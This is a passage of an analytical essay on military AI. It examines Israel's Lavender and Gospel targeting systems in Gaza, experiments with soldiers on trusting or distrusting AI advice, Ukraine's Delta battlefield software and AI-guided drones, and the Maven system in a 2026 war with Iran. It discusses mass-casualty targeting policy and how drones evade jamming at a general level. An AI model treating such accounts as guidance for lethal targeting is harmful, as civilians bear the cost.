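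The size and working habits of military headquarters can help decide between Allen and Husain's hyperwar forecast and Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic argument. The forecast implies that headquarters will have fewer people making fewer choices. The economic argument implies that they will need more lawyers, analysts and political advisers, and will argue longer about what the predictions are for. A small headquarters that fights well would support the hyperwar forecast, while a small one that efficiently strikes the wrong targets would support the economic argument.

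To test Johnson's claim, researchers would need to trace individual events from a machine's error or success to a change in what a government wanted, and note how long ministers had to respond. To test Payne's, they would need to put people and machines in the same crisis and compare when each escalates, bluffs or backs down. They would have to include people because human leaders have done all of these things for poor reasons, and a machine that escalates in a third of its games is alarming only if experienced officials would have escalated less often.

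## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza, and experiments on deference to such systems

Critics of military AI can support the filtering argument with a detailed example from the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence used software to recommend buildings to bomb and people to kill, and journalists reported that officers approved its recommendations while barely checking them. If the reports are right, the software had done most of the choosing before an officer saw a name. However, some researchers who have since tested similar software with soldiers found soldiers who trusted it too little.

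Most of what the public knows about Lavender, the system that recommends people as targets, comes from one investigation that Yuval Abraham published on 3 April 2024 in the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call. His sources were intelligence officers who had worked with the system. Many news organisations repeated the story, which makes the evidence look broader than it is, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that the sources were unnamed and unverified. Human Rights Watch (2024) used broader evidence for its account of the military's digital tools, including personal data on Gaza residents that the military had apparently put online by mistake.

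### From data to a list

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and facilities as targets. In earlier wars the Israeli air force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI. The military therefore set up a targeting directorate, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to fill a "bank" of targets before the next war. The directorate pools drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and records of how individuals and groups move. Both journalists and the military say that software then processes this material and produces targets much faster than analysts could.

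It is hard to pin down how much faster these systems make targeting. A former military leader who worked on them told the Washington Post, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that software had compressed a week's work into 30 minutes. A headline in The Conversation gives a figure of 100 bombing targets a day, and the article quotes a former intelligence officer who called Gospel "a mass assassination factory". *Algorithmic targeting* (2025), from the Belgian peace research group GRIP, repeats the military's claim that it struck over 1,500 targets with Gospel in the "first month" of the 2021 war, but that war lasted eleven days.

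*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a hundred targets a year from human analysts in earlier years with fifty a day from an AI system. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, offers these numbers as an illustration rather than as measurements. A safer claim is that the air force used to run out of targets and that the directorate existed to prevent this.

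According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of the investigation, Lavender used mass surveillance to give every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. Programs of this kind usually learn from records of known members and then look for people who resemble them, so a militant's brother or landlord might score higher than a stranger. The scores have no effect until somebody chooses a cut-off. Everyone above it goes on the list, which, according to Democracy Now!, held as many as 37,000 names.

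An officer then checked the name. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and signalled when one of them entered the family home. The army struck these homes with unguided bombs, according to the investigation as archived in the AI Incident Database.

The human check on Lavender's targets attracted the most attention. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer says that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent "20 seconds" on a target, enough to make sure that it was a man. The army did not require anyone to find out why Lavender had picked a name or to look at the raw intelligence. According to Common Dreams, the officers accepted that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time.

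Some arithmetic shows what was at stake in those seconds. Twenty seconds for each of 37,000 names comes to about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one officer. At an hour a name, fifty officers would have needed more than four months. Proper review was possible, in other words, but it would have taken a lot of people and slowed the campaign. And if the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong to Hamas's military wing. (The list counts people the system marked, which isn't the same as people the army attacked.)

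### What the military denies, and what came out later

The Israeli military said that +972 had exaggerated the role and impact of both systems. It describes its software as tools for managing intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* compares the tools, by that description, to programs that clean up data and output correlations, but notes that they would still count as decision support. Whether the output is in effect a list of people to kill or a database that highlights people for analysts to consider depends on what the analysts do next, which is disputed.

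Researchers outside Israel have also doubted the claim about seconds. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of West Point cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the early reporting was "likely incorrect". They cite the Washington Post's investigation and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This is a limited defence, because it moves the weak point from the officer at the screen to the commander who wrote the rules, and a lax rule can lead to the same deaths as a hurried review.

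Later evidence is more about the rules and the results than the software. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) cites a former British army officer with strong Israeli military connections, who said that target officers seemed content to confirm a strike at a probability of 80 percent. This second-hand account is compatible with the earlier figure, since a list of everyone above 80 percent can easily average 90.

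The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that, as of May 2025, 83 percent of the Palestinians killed by Israeli forces in Gaza were civilians. By 2026, Israeli army estimates and official Palestinian records both put the dead at more than 71,000. These figures show how deadly the war was for civilians, but not how many people died because of a program's recommendation, since bombing a family home after a correct identification also kills mostly civilians.

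### The settings that people chose

In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, Lavender's score was a prediction, and most of what turned it into a strike was judgement.

Suppose that 1,000 people score between 80 and 90, and that each score accurately gives the percentage chance that the person is a militant. If a commander lowers the cut-off from 90 to 80, he adds all of them to the list, including roughly 150 who are not militants.

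Commanders also decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable in a strike. Nordot gives the reported limits as 15 or 20 for a low-level Hamas member and as many as 100 for a Hamas commander, and according to the investigation, the army loosened these limits in the early weeks of the war. With a list that is right nine times in ten, strikes that each killed 20 civilians would kill about 22 civilians for each junior militant killed. Many strikes will have killed fewer civilians than the limit allowed.

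The army also chose to pursue low-level members as well as commanders, to wait until they were at home, where they were easy to find but were with their families, and to use unguided bombs. One officer defended the limited review of junior suspects by saying, "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target", and added that such people did not justify the manpower. He may have been right about the manpower, but only because his superiors had already decided to target so many junior suspects.

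Machine prediction and human judgement were hard to separate in at least two places. According to the investigation, software also estimated how many civilians were in a house, and the estimates were inaccurate, so an officer who kept to a limit of 20 could still approve a strike that exceeded it. The Washington Post found that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence had come from human analysts or from a machine. A general who wanted to hold machine output to a stricter standard would therefore have had trouble identifying it. Several officers had long worried that the technology hid underlying flaws.

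### Did the supply of targets drive the campaign?

Shereshevsky, with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University, has made the best argument that using software to find targets in bulk could make a campaign far more destructive without any strike being illegal. The laws of war forbid an army to target civilians deliberately, and they permit but never oblige it to attack enemy fighters. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they couldn't find or reach them all. The software removes the last of these reasons, so what an army can do rises towards the limit of what the law allows.

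Running out of targets can act like one of Clausewitz's pauses in war. If an air force runs out after three weeks, its government has an occasion to ask what purpose further bombing would serve, and a full target bank removes that occasion. RUSI also lists pressure to create and approve large numbers of targets among the likely causes of shallow review, along with automation bias and fatigue. An organisation under that pressure may come to treat the number of targets as the purpose of its work, as the Pentagon did with body counts.

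But the order of events suggests that the software did not drive the policy. The military built the directorate because it already wanted more targets than people could supply. The head of a clandestine Israeli intelligence unit had set out a vision of AI-powered warfare in a pseudonymous book, *The Human–Machine Team*. After the attack of 7 October, commanders gave sweeping approval to Lavender's lists and loosened the limits on civilian deaths. Abraham himself attributes the destruction of whole families to the systems combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy. With a cut-off of 98 and a limit of zero civilian deaths, the same software would have produced a short list of targets and led to fewer strikes.

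In the 2021 war, Israel's military already had Gospel and used it heavily, yet the fighting ended after eleven days, when Egypt brokered a ceasefire. A long list of targets evidently did not prevent the government from stopping when it wanted to. The comparison with the war that followed 7 October is imperfect, because Israel had suffered no similar attack before the 2021 war and its aims then were smaller. But the difference in aims is a fairly convincing political explanation for why the later war lasted longer.

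The evidence fits a policy that called for many targets and software that supplied them. Showing that the target list had displaced strategic judgement would require evidence that is so far missing, such as minutes or testimony showing that ministers or generals kept the war going because targets remained, or counted targets struck as progress towards ending Hamas's rule. Shereshevsky leaves open whether a war of such deep hostility would have been much less destructive without the software. His proposed remedies also fit this reading, because they restrict settings that commanders choose. One would presume a software-assisted strike illegal once expected civilian harm passed a fixed number, and another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He admits that the first could reward an enemy for hiding among civilians, and that lawyers would struggle to define the second.

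### Testing whether reviewers merely confirm

Legal scholars often attribute rubber-stamping to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, even when it is wrong. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo (2025), for example, examines how cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight. Shereshevsky complains that many of his colleagues assume automation bias without evidence and overlook algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Research on high-risk settings has found algorithm aversion too.

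The most direct test is *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Bruce Schneier reproduced on his blog (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. It also reports that features explaining the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion.

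Shereshevsky describes what is almost certainly the same study, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a simulated decision in which participants assess intelligence on a possible target from either an AI or human analysts. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when they believed human intelligence officers had supplied the information. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. A reader who commented on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures and tables, says participants in the second experiment saw three items of source data with each proposed strike. The reader also says that men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

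This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers accept whatever a computer tells them, and it comes from the army whose conduct started the debate. But neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky gives the size of the gap, and aversion here only describes how officers treat one source compared with another. Suppose officers approve 80 percent of targets from analysts and 60 percent of targets from software. They are averse to the algorithm, but if analysts supply 100 targets and the software supplies 1,000, they will approve 80 from the analysts and 600 from the software.

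The result about explanations is also ambiguous. Seeing the source data might help people judge each case better, which is how the abstract presents it, or the extra detail might simply make the machine more persuasive. It would help to know whether explanations led people to reject more bad recommendations as well as accept more good ones.

### Cadets, the public and a picture of an aeroplane

Kahn and colleagues could check whether people were right, because their task had a correct answer. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from an identical survey in 2022. The public sample came from nine countries and, to match the cadets, included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

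Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then saw an identification from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this advice was correct and whether its source was described as having "undergone extensive testing" or as still in training.

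The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer, and only from rounds with AI advice:

| | West Point cadets (516 trials) | Public (1,592 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change answer to follow correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

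The top row understates deference because its totals include trials in which the advice was correct and could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The second row probably exaggerates aversion a great deal. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 easy trials with AI advice, and the table has 516. It therefore seems to include all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's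 first answer. This problem does not affect the finding that cadets follow bad advice less often than the public, but it probably invalidates the finding that aversion is ten times as common as bias among cadets.

The reason the cadets did better is uncertain. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training in its headline, but the study did not assign training at random. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice while the public scored 52 percent, which is close to chance. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores but not for all the other traits West Point selects for. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told the outlet that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

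The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often on advice from an AI (6.5 percent of trials) as on advice from a human (6.1 percent). Testing made more difference, as they changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the source had been extensively tested, against 4.6 percent otherwise. The Israeli participants, by contrast, did care who had produced the intelligence, most of all when civilians would die. The cadets were looking at tail fins and had no civilians to consider. People may accept an algorithm's help in identifying a target more readily than its help in deciding to kill.

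### What senior officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military will draw its generals and admirals. These officers are closer to deciding a war's aims than cadets and targeting staff, who do not decide them. He ran the survey in October 2023 and published it in January 2026.

He used a conjoint design, in which respondents rate a series of invented cases whose features vary at random. This lets the researcher estimate how much each feature affects the ratings. Each officer read about a large war against an enemy of similar strength, in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Nine features varied, including the technology's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, the civilians it killed, the soldiers it saved, and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust on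 a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust, with the highest level lowering it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 over none. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a mixture of human and machine control, and lowered it further when the purpose was to carry out strikes. Officers also trusted the mixture more than a fully manual system. Adoption of the technology by China or Russia made no difference to their trust, which slightly weakens the competition argument.

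The officers' answers were cautious. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". But Lushenko notes that his survey does not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis, and what officers say they would trust may differ from what they would approve during one.

A bigger difficulty is that the study is less about strategy than its title suggests. The scenario concerns a piece of military technology on the ground, in the air or in space, used for tasks such as strikes, intelligence and relaying communications. No officer had to consider a machine's advice on whether to accept a ceasefire. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, because these officers spend their careers connecting tactics to strategic ends, and he invites sceptics to repeat the survey with cases about deterrence or ending a war. Until somebody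 does, the survey is evidence of what senior officers want from AI on the battlefield, but only weak evidence of what they would accept from it in strategic decisions.

### Why the experiments and the Gaza reports can both be true

A reviewer who distrusts a system may still approve its output because he has orders to. Abraham's sources say the army told officers they could adopt Lavender's lists without checking the reasons behind them. An officer who then spends 20 seconds on a name is following procedure. Kahn and colleagues likewise write that standing procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, in which case the fault would lie with the organisation and not with anyone's psychology. Experiments on individual bias can't detect this, because their participants are free to reject the system's recommendations.

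Refusing a recommendation also has little consequence in a laboratory. The cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey, and nobody was waiting for their list. In Gaza a refusal meant one target fewer for superiors who wanted more, and perhaps an armed man left alive to kill the reviewer's friends. Both approving and refusing had graver consequences there. The experiments capture the reluctance to kill bystanders on a computer's recommendation quite well. They capture anger and fear less well, although the reported link between vengefulness and approval in the Israeli study suggests how those emotions might affect decisions.

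Time pressure alone explains less of the deference to these systems than one might expect. The cadets had as little as 7 seconds to identify an aircraft, less than Lavender's reviewers reportedly spent on each man, and they still resisted most of the bad advice. But they made only ten identifications, in a survey with a median length of 12 minutes. A targeting officer might make hundreds of such decisions in a week and may not stay as vigilant throughout.

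Experience with the system probably matters even more. The experimenters randomised their AI's accuracy, so it was wrong about half the time, and anyone who could see the aircraft soon had reason to distrust it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has checked fifty names and found forty-five correct has learned that checking usually finds no error, and is then less likely to catch the next one.

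The experiments also asked people to choose between an AI's recommendation and a human analyst's, a choice that may not have existed in the war. For most of the junior suspects on Lavender's list, there was probably no analyst's file to rely on instead, so rejecting the machine's recommendation meant not targeting that person.

An army could measure how much shift length, quotas and the penalty for refusing affect whether reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in a training system and varying each factor. In Gaza, better reviewers who spent an hour on each name might have spared many of the roughly 3,700 people wrongly on the list, but they would have had no say over the limit of 20 civilians or the decision to wait until a man was at home.

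## Ukraine and Russia: what happens when both sides speed up

Russia and Ukraine have both spent years shortening the time between seeing a target and hitting it, and each keeps adjusting to the other. Their war can therefore be used to test the competition argument, while the war in Gaza cannot, because only one side there had the software. If the argument is right, the faster army should be winning, and both armies should be removing people from the "decide" step.

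### Where the twenty minutes went

Ukraine's main tool is Delta, a shared digital map of the battlefield. In the New York Times report *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) trace it to volunteers who used drones in 2014 to find artillery targets in eastern Ukraine. The volunteers' sightings reached the guns through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time anyone could fire. Delta replaced the calls with a marker that every nearby unit can see. The army clung to paper maps for years, but the system spread after the 2022 invasion. Denys Shmyhal then ordered its use at all levels of the armed forces, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025).

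James Andreasen's *Borrow What Works*, published by the Modern War Institute, explains which step each part shortens. A program called Vezha collects live video from many drones, and another called Avengers searches it for vehicles. A person then decides what Avengers has found and publishes it to Delta. The commander responsible for that area already has authority to fire, so he can assign a weapon at once. Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American group assisting Ukraine, writes that in the US Army the same report would usually go up through an intelligence section and a headquarters before coming back down.

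Ukraine's defence ministry says that Avengers identifies 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in the video, taking about 2.2 seconds for each item. Missing the other 30 percent matters little while crews still watch their own screens, but it would matter more if they stopped.

Other programs speed up the choice of weapon. GIS Arta assigns targets to available guns according to the type of target, its position and the guns' range. New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* compares it to a taxi app. Cooper's post *….and now something entirely different…* covers Kropyva, which sends a marked position to nearby artillery and coordinates the fire. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026) covers a newer system whose developer promises to cut the cost of hitting a target by about 30 percent,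 partly because gunners need fewer ranging shots. Saving shells may matter more than speed to an army with less artillery than its enemy.

*Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes* (Epstein, 2025) also gives times for these systems, as does Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, which relays a story in The Times.

| System | Interval | Before | After | Source |
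|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIS Arta, 2022 | Receiving a location to starting an attack | 20 minutes | 1–2 minutes | Asia Business Daily |
| Kropyva | Engaging an unplanned target | About 3 minutes | 1 minute | Cooper |
| Delta, 2025 | Spotting to striking | Not given | Often under 2 minutes | Epstein |
| Delta, 2026 (one battalion) | Reporting a position to first artillery rounds | At least 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes | Méheut and Konovalova |

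These times come mostly from people who use or promote the systems, and they start and stop timing at different points. The early figure probably describes a good day and the later one an ordinary day, since artillery is unlikely to have become slower between 2022 and 2026.

Russia has its own network, Strelets, for connecting observers to guns. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* found that some Russian targeting cycles took three minutes and others 30. Three minutes is close to the physical limit, because a 155mm shell needs 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometres. That is about two-fifths of the fastest cycle, and software can't shorten it. Drones are slower still. One flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres, so a two-minute strike usually requires a drone that is already close by.

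In Ukraine, most of the time saved seems to have come from removing the people who relayed messages. A person still approves strikes, but does so faster because he no longer has to ask a distant headquarters. Neither army has published timings for each step, so outsiders can't say how much more time removing him would save.

### Jamming and the answers to it

Most small attack drones are "first-person-view" (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The video and the commands travel by radio, so a jammer can block them with radio noise. Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but by 2024 they were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. That July, a Ukrainian official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, that most FPV units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and that new pilots might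 manage only 10 percent. The official predicted that AI-guided drones would hit their targets about 80 percent of the time.

Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming by sending signals through a thin cable that unwinds behind them. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports that Russia has been especially active with these drones. Ukraine uses them too, according to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, and by 2026 it was also protecting its main supply roads with nets, which work against approaching drones whether they are controlled by radio or cable.

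Another way is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The pilot chooses a target, and software tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone for the last several hundred metres, the distance given in Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*. According to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. Russian developers presented a self-homing drone, the Tyuvik, three months later and announced serial production in May 2025.

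Ukraine took longer to field these drones in large numbers. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that Ukraine had about 10,000 AI-guided drones, or 0.5 percent of its drone purchases. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst in Washington, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought that year to have such guidance. It is unclear whether the military reached that share, but Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot described hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said he could not have done it without the software.

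Breaking Defense also reported that an AI-guided drone was three or four times as likely to hit as a remote-controlled one. The average unit in the 2024 figures already hit 50 percent of the time, so its rate couldn't have tripled. A gain that large is possible only for pilots who start at a third or less, such as beginners or crews facing heavy jamming. Andreasen found that experienced pilots often prefer to fly the last stretch by hand because they hit more often than the software does. A good pilot can cope with a half-hidden target and see when the tracker has locked on to the wrong thing.

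By 2026 both armies had also changed how they moved. Zagorodnyuk describes Russian assault groups of a handful of soldiers, who spread out and hide because drones quickly find anything larger. Ukrainian troops increasingly advance and bring up supplies at night, in bad weather or under trees. Both armies now seek out fog, which Clausewitz counted as friction. In November, according to Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the month's fighting, Russian commanders tried to use the autumn weather to rush vehicles and infantry forward.

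Jamming, more than the need for speed, has taken the pilot out of the last part of the attack. A self-guiding drone doesn't arrive any faster, but it can still hit its target after the pilot loses contact. In most cases, the pilot still chooses the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. This may change if jamming starts to cut the link before the pilot has found a target.

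Honcharuk (2026), in *Time Domain*, makes a better version of the competition argument. He thinks the side that adapts faster wins, and that an advantage sometimes lasts only weeks before the enemy counters it. He argues that a unit that updates its drones and tactics every six weeks will outperform one that does so once a year, even with fewer people and weapons. Honcharuk is a former Ukrainian prime minister who now chairs a defence-technology company. He mostly examines units that succeeded, so his cases can't show how many quick adapters failed. The dates for self-guiding drones also suggest that a software update can take only weeks but a new guidance method takes a year or more.

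If he is right, though, the competition that matters most is between human organisations. The units he admires have their own analysts, engineers and workshops. David Parnas worried about a war too short for repairs in the field, but this war is in its fifth year, and Ukraine has built much of its army around making such repairs.

### The pace of the front

In late November 2026, the Ukrainian General Staff counted over 130 engagements in a single day, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have advanced in two areas of Donetsk Oblast*. Russia's net gain over the whole month was just under 20 square kilometres, according to an AFP analysis of ISW data in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. That averages out to a square about 800 metres on each side per day. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, note that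 Russian troops seized or consolidated nearly 197 square kilometres but lost ground elsewhere. Ukraine put Russian losses for the month at 68,104 killed or seriously wounded, though armies' counts of enemy casualties are unreliable.

Advocates of speed can point out that Ukraine, with fewer soldiers but better software, has almost stopped Russia's larger army. Russia gained 1,874 square miles in 2025 but only 46 in the first ten months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles*. Bondar told the New York Times that Russia was developing an equivalent to Delta but that Ukraine still had an edge.

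The timing fits less well. Ukraine already had fast artillery software in 2022. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reported that Delta verified 130,000 Russian targets in two months of 2025. That is more than 2,000 a day, in a year when Russia was taking hundreds of square kilometres a month. George Barros of ISW attributes the change in 2026 to Ukraine's mid-range strikes on supply routes. Russian lorries can no longer drive to within about 20 miles of the front with little fear of attack, as they could in 2025. AI guidance probably helped the drones used in these strikes get through jamming, but Ukraine mainly gained the ability to strike farther behind the front.

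Ukraine's advances have also been slow. Its soldiers can hit a vehicle within minutes of seeing it but still need weeks or months to take a district. Ukraine spent the summer preparing Operation Vivaldi, a counterattack near Lyman that began in September and had retaken 107 square miles by mid-October, according to the general in charge. An offensive around Oleksandrivka that began in January has recovered 875 square kilometres, according to President Zelensky, as reported in Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026).

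### Do the two sides' speeds cancel out?

Exercises show what happens when only one side is fast. According to Andreasen, a roughly platoon-sized group of Ukrainian drone specialists stopped an American armoured brigade at a US Army training centre in Germany. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian drone teams devastated NATO formations in simulations. Their opponents had no system like Delta and only a few days to respond. Russia has had years to adapt, and against Russia the same methods produce a front that hardly moves. Exercises differ from wars in other ways, but the contrast supports the idea that two fast armies largely neutralise each other.

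Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues that the new tools currently favour the defender. This is a better explanation than the two sides' speeds cancelling out, which would leave the front moving about as much as it did when both were slow. An armoured vehicle crossing five kilometres of open ground at 20 kilometres an hour is exposed for 15 minutes. If the defender needs 20 minutes to react, the vehicle gets across, but if he needs four, he has time for three attempts to hit it. The soldiers it is attacking can stay in their dugouts. Both sides have the faster weapons, but whoever moves suffers more from them. In Clausewitz's arithmetic, *b* has grown, and so has the gap of 2*b* between attacking and defending.

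The defender's advantage isn't permanent. In Operation Vivaldi, Ukrainian forces cut Russian supplies, watched Russian positions and attacked Russian drone pilots before moving their armoured vehicles forward. Barros notes that the corps involved was one of Ukraine's best and had ample resources, so it is uncertain whether others can repeat this.

The other explanation for the slow front is that Russia is running short of soldiers where it needs them, which has little to do with software. Viktor Tregubov, a Ukrainian military spokesman quoted in UA.News' *Potencjał ofensywny sił zbrojnych Federacji Rosyjskiej na linii starcia stopniowo maleje* (2026), says that Russia cannot replace its losses quickly enough and has to concentrate on a few sectors. Ukraine also lacks infantry. It made about four million drones in 2025 and may make five or six million in 2026, but Horowitz and colleagues estimate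 that $25 billion to $40 billion of its defence production capacity is underused because it lacks money.

They also doubt that better drones make a settlement more likely while Vladimir Putin refuses to negotiate. A government that is losing at the front can put pressure on its enemy elsewhere. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russia was intensifying its attacks on Kyiv and other cities in early December.

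The two explanations are hard to separate, because drones directed by fast software cause many of the losses that Russia can't replace. Speed seems to explain fairly well why attacks fail, but it explains much less about why the war continues, since an army that loses men faster than it recruits them can keep fighting as long as its government accepts the losses. Recruitment and production take months and limit the campaign, and saving another minute on each strike changes those limits only slowly.

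### Who made the strategic decisions

Russia's old-fashioned plan for 2026 was for two forces to advance from north and south and encircle the fortified cities of the Donetsk region. When that failed, Russian commanders sent more infantry towards the town of Dobropillia. Putin also has to decide whether to order another mobilisation, which Smart and Pfarrer consider politically dangerous for him. He knows roughly how many men he is losing, but it is difficult to judge how much Russians will put up with.

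Donald Trump asked Ukraine on 13 September and again on 10 October to stop its long-range strikes on Russian oil refineries, according to Hill's *Ukraine Update* of 30 November 2026, a blog that favours the strikes. Ukraine attacked a refinery on 15 October and then paused the strikes until 30 October. Hill does not show that Trump's request caused the pause, but he reports that Russian repairs raised fuel output while it lasted. The software that allows three-minute kill chains in this war did not prevent a two-week pause.

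The ceasefire talks have moved at the pace of diplomats travelling between meetings. Hill's *Ukraine Update* of 17 November 2026 gives the best available account of the November round, though a hostile one. Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, held talks in Abu Dhabi, then saw Putin in Moscow and met Zelensky in Dublin on 13 November. They brought a proposal that Ukraine give up parts of the eastern Donbas in exchange for NATO membership, while Putin was still demanding that NATO return to its 1997 borders. European leaders formed their own group to prevent Washington and Moscow from settling the matter without them.

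None of these accounts describes software as contributing to any of the decisions. The nearest official claim is in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's DELTA AI becomes a digital weapon*, where Shmyhal describes a move towards "data-driven warfare" in which analytics help with critical decisions. He does not specify which decisions. In August 2026 the defence ministry's AI centre presented SPECTR, a chatbot linked to Delta that commanders would soon be able to test when planning attacks. That would bring software closer to influencing which operations commanders choose, but still far from influencing the terms of a ceasefire.

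Governments rarely publish what their advisers show them, so Delta may have influenced these choices in ways journalists could not see. Scorekeeping may be one of those ways. Honcharuk cites a brigade's place in a Delta ranking and the dollar value of the Russian equipment it has destroyed as proof of its quality. A brigade that wants to rise in such a ranking has a reason to attack whatever scores well, whether or not destroying it helps to hold Kostiantynivka or make Russia accept terms.

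## Maven in the 2026 war with Iran: what was speeded up

Ukraine's software mostly shortens the last part of the kill chain, between sighting a target and firing at it. In the air war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American software also shortened the earlier work, in which staff pick targets, match them with weapons and write them into a plan. That work is closer to strategy, because choosing what to bomb requires some idea of what the bombing is meant to achieve.

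### Maven and Claude

The software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, when the military's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project first but left in 2018 after its employees protested.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how people use the system. By 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, which the user sees on one map with radar readings and other intelligence. The user can then compare the time, distance and fuel for the aircraft or missiles that could reach a target, order the strike and watch the result. Staff used to do this across eight or nine separate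 systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that people had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the Iraq war's main targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But an exercise doesn't test whether the intelligence about a real country is up to date. An army that needs about a hundredth of the staff also still has to decide whether the spare people will check targets, look for more targets or leave.

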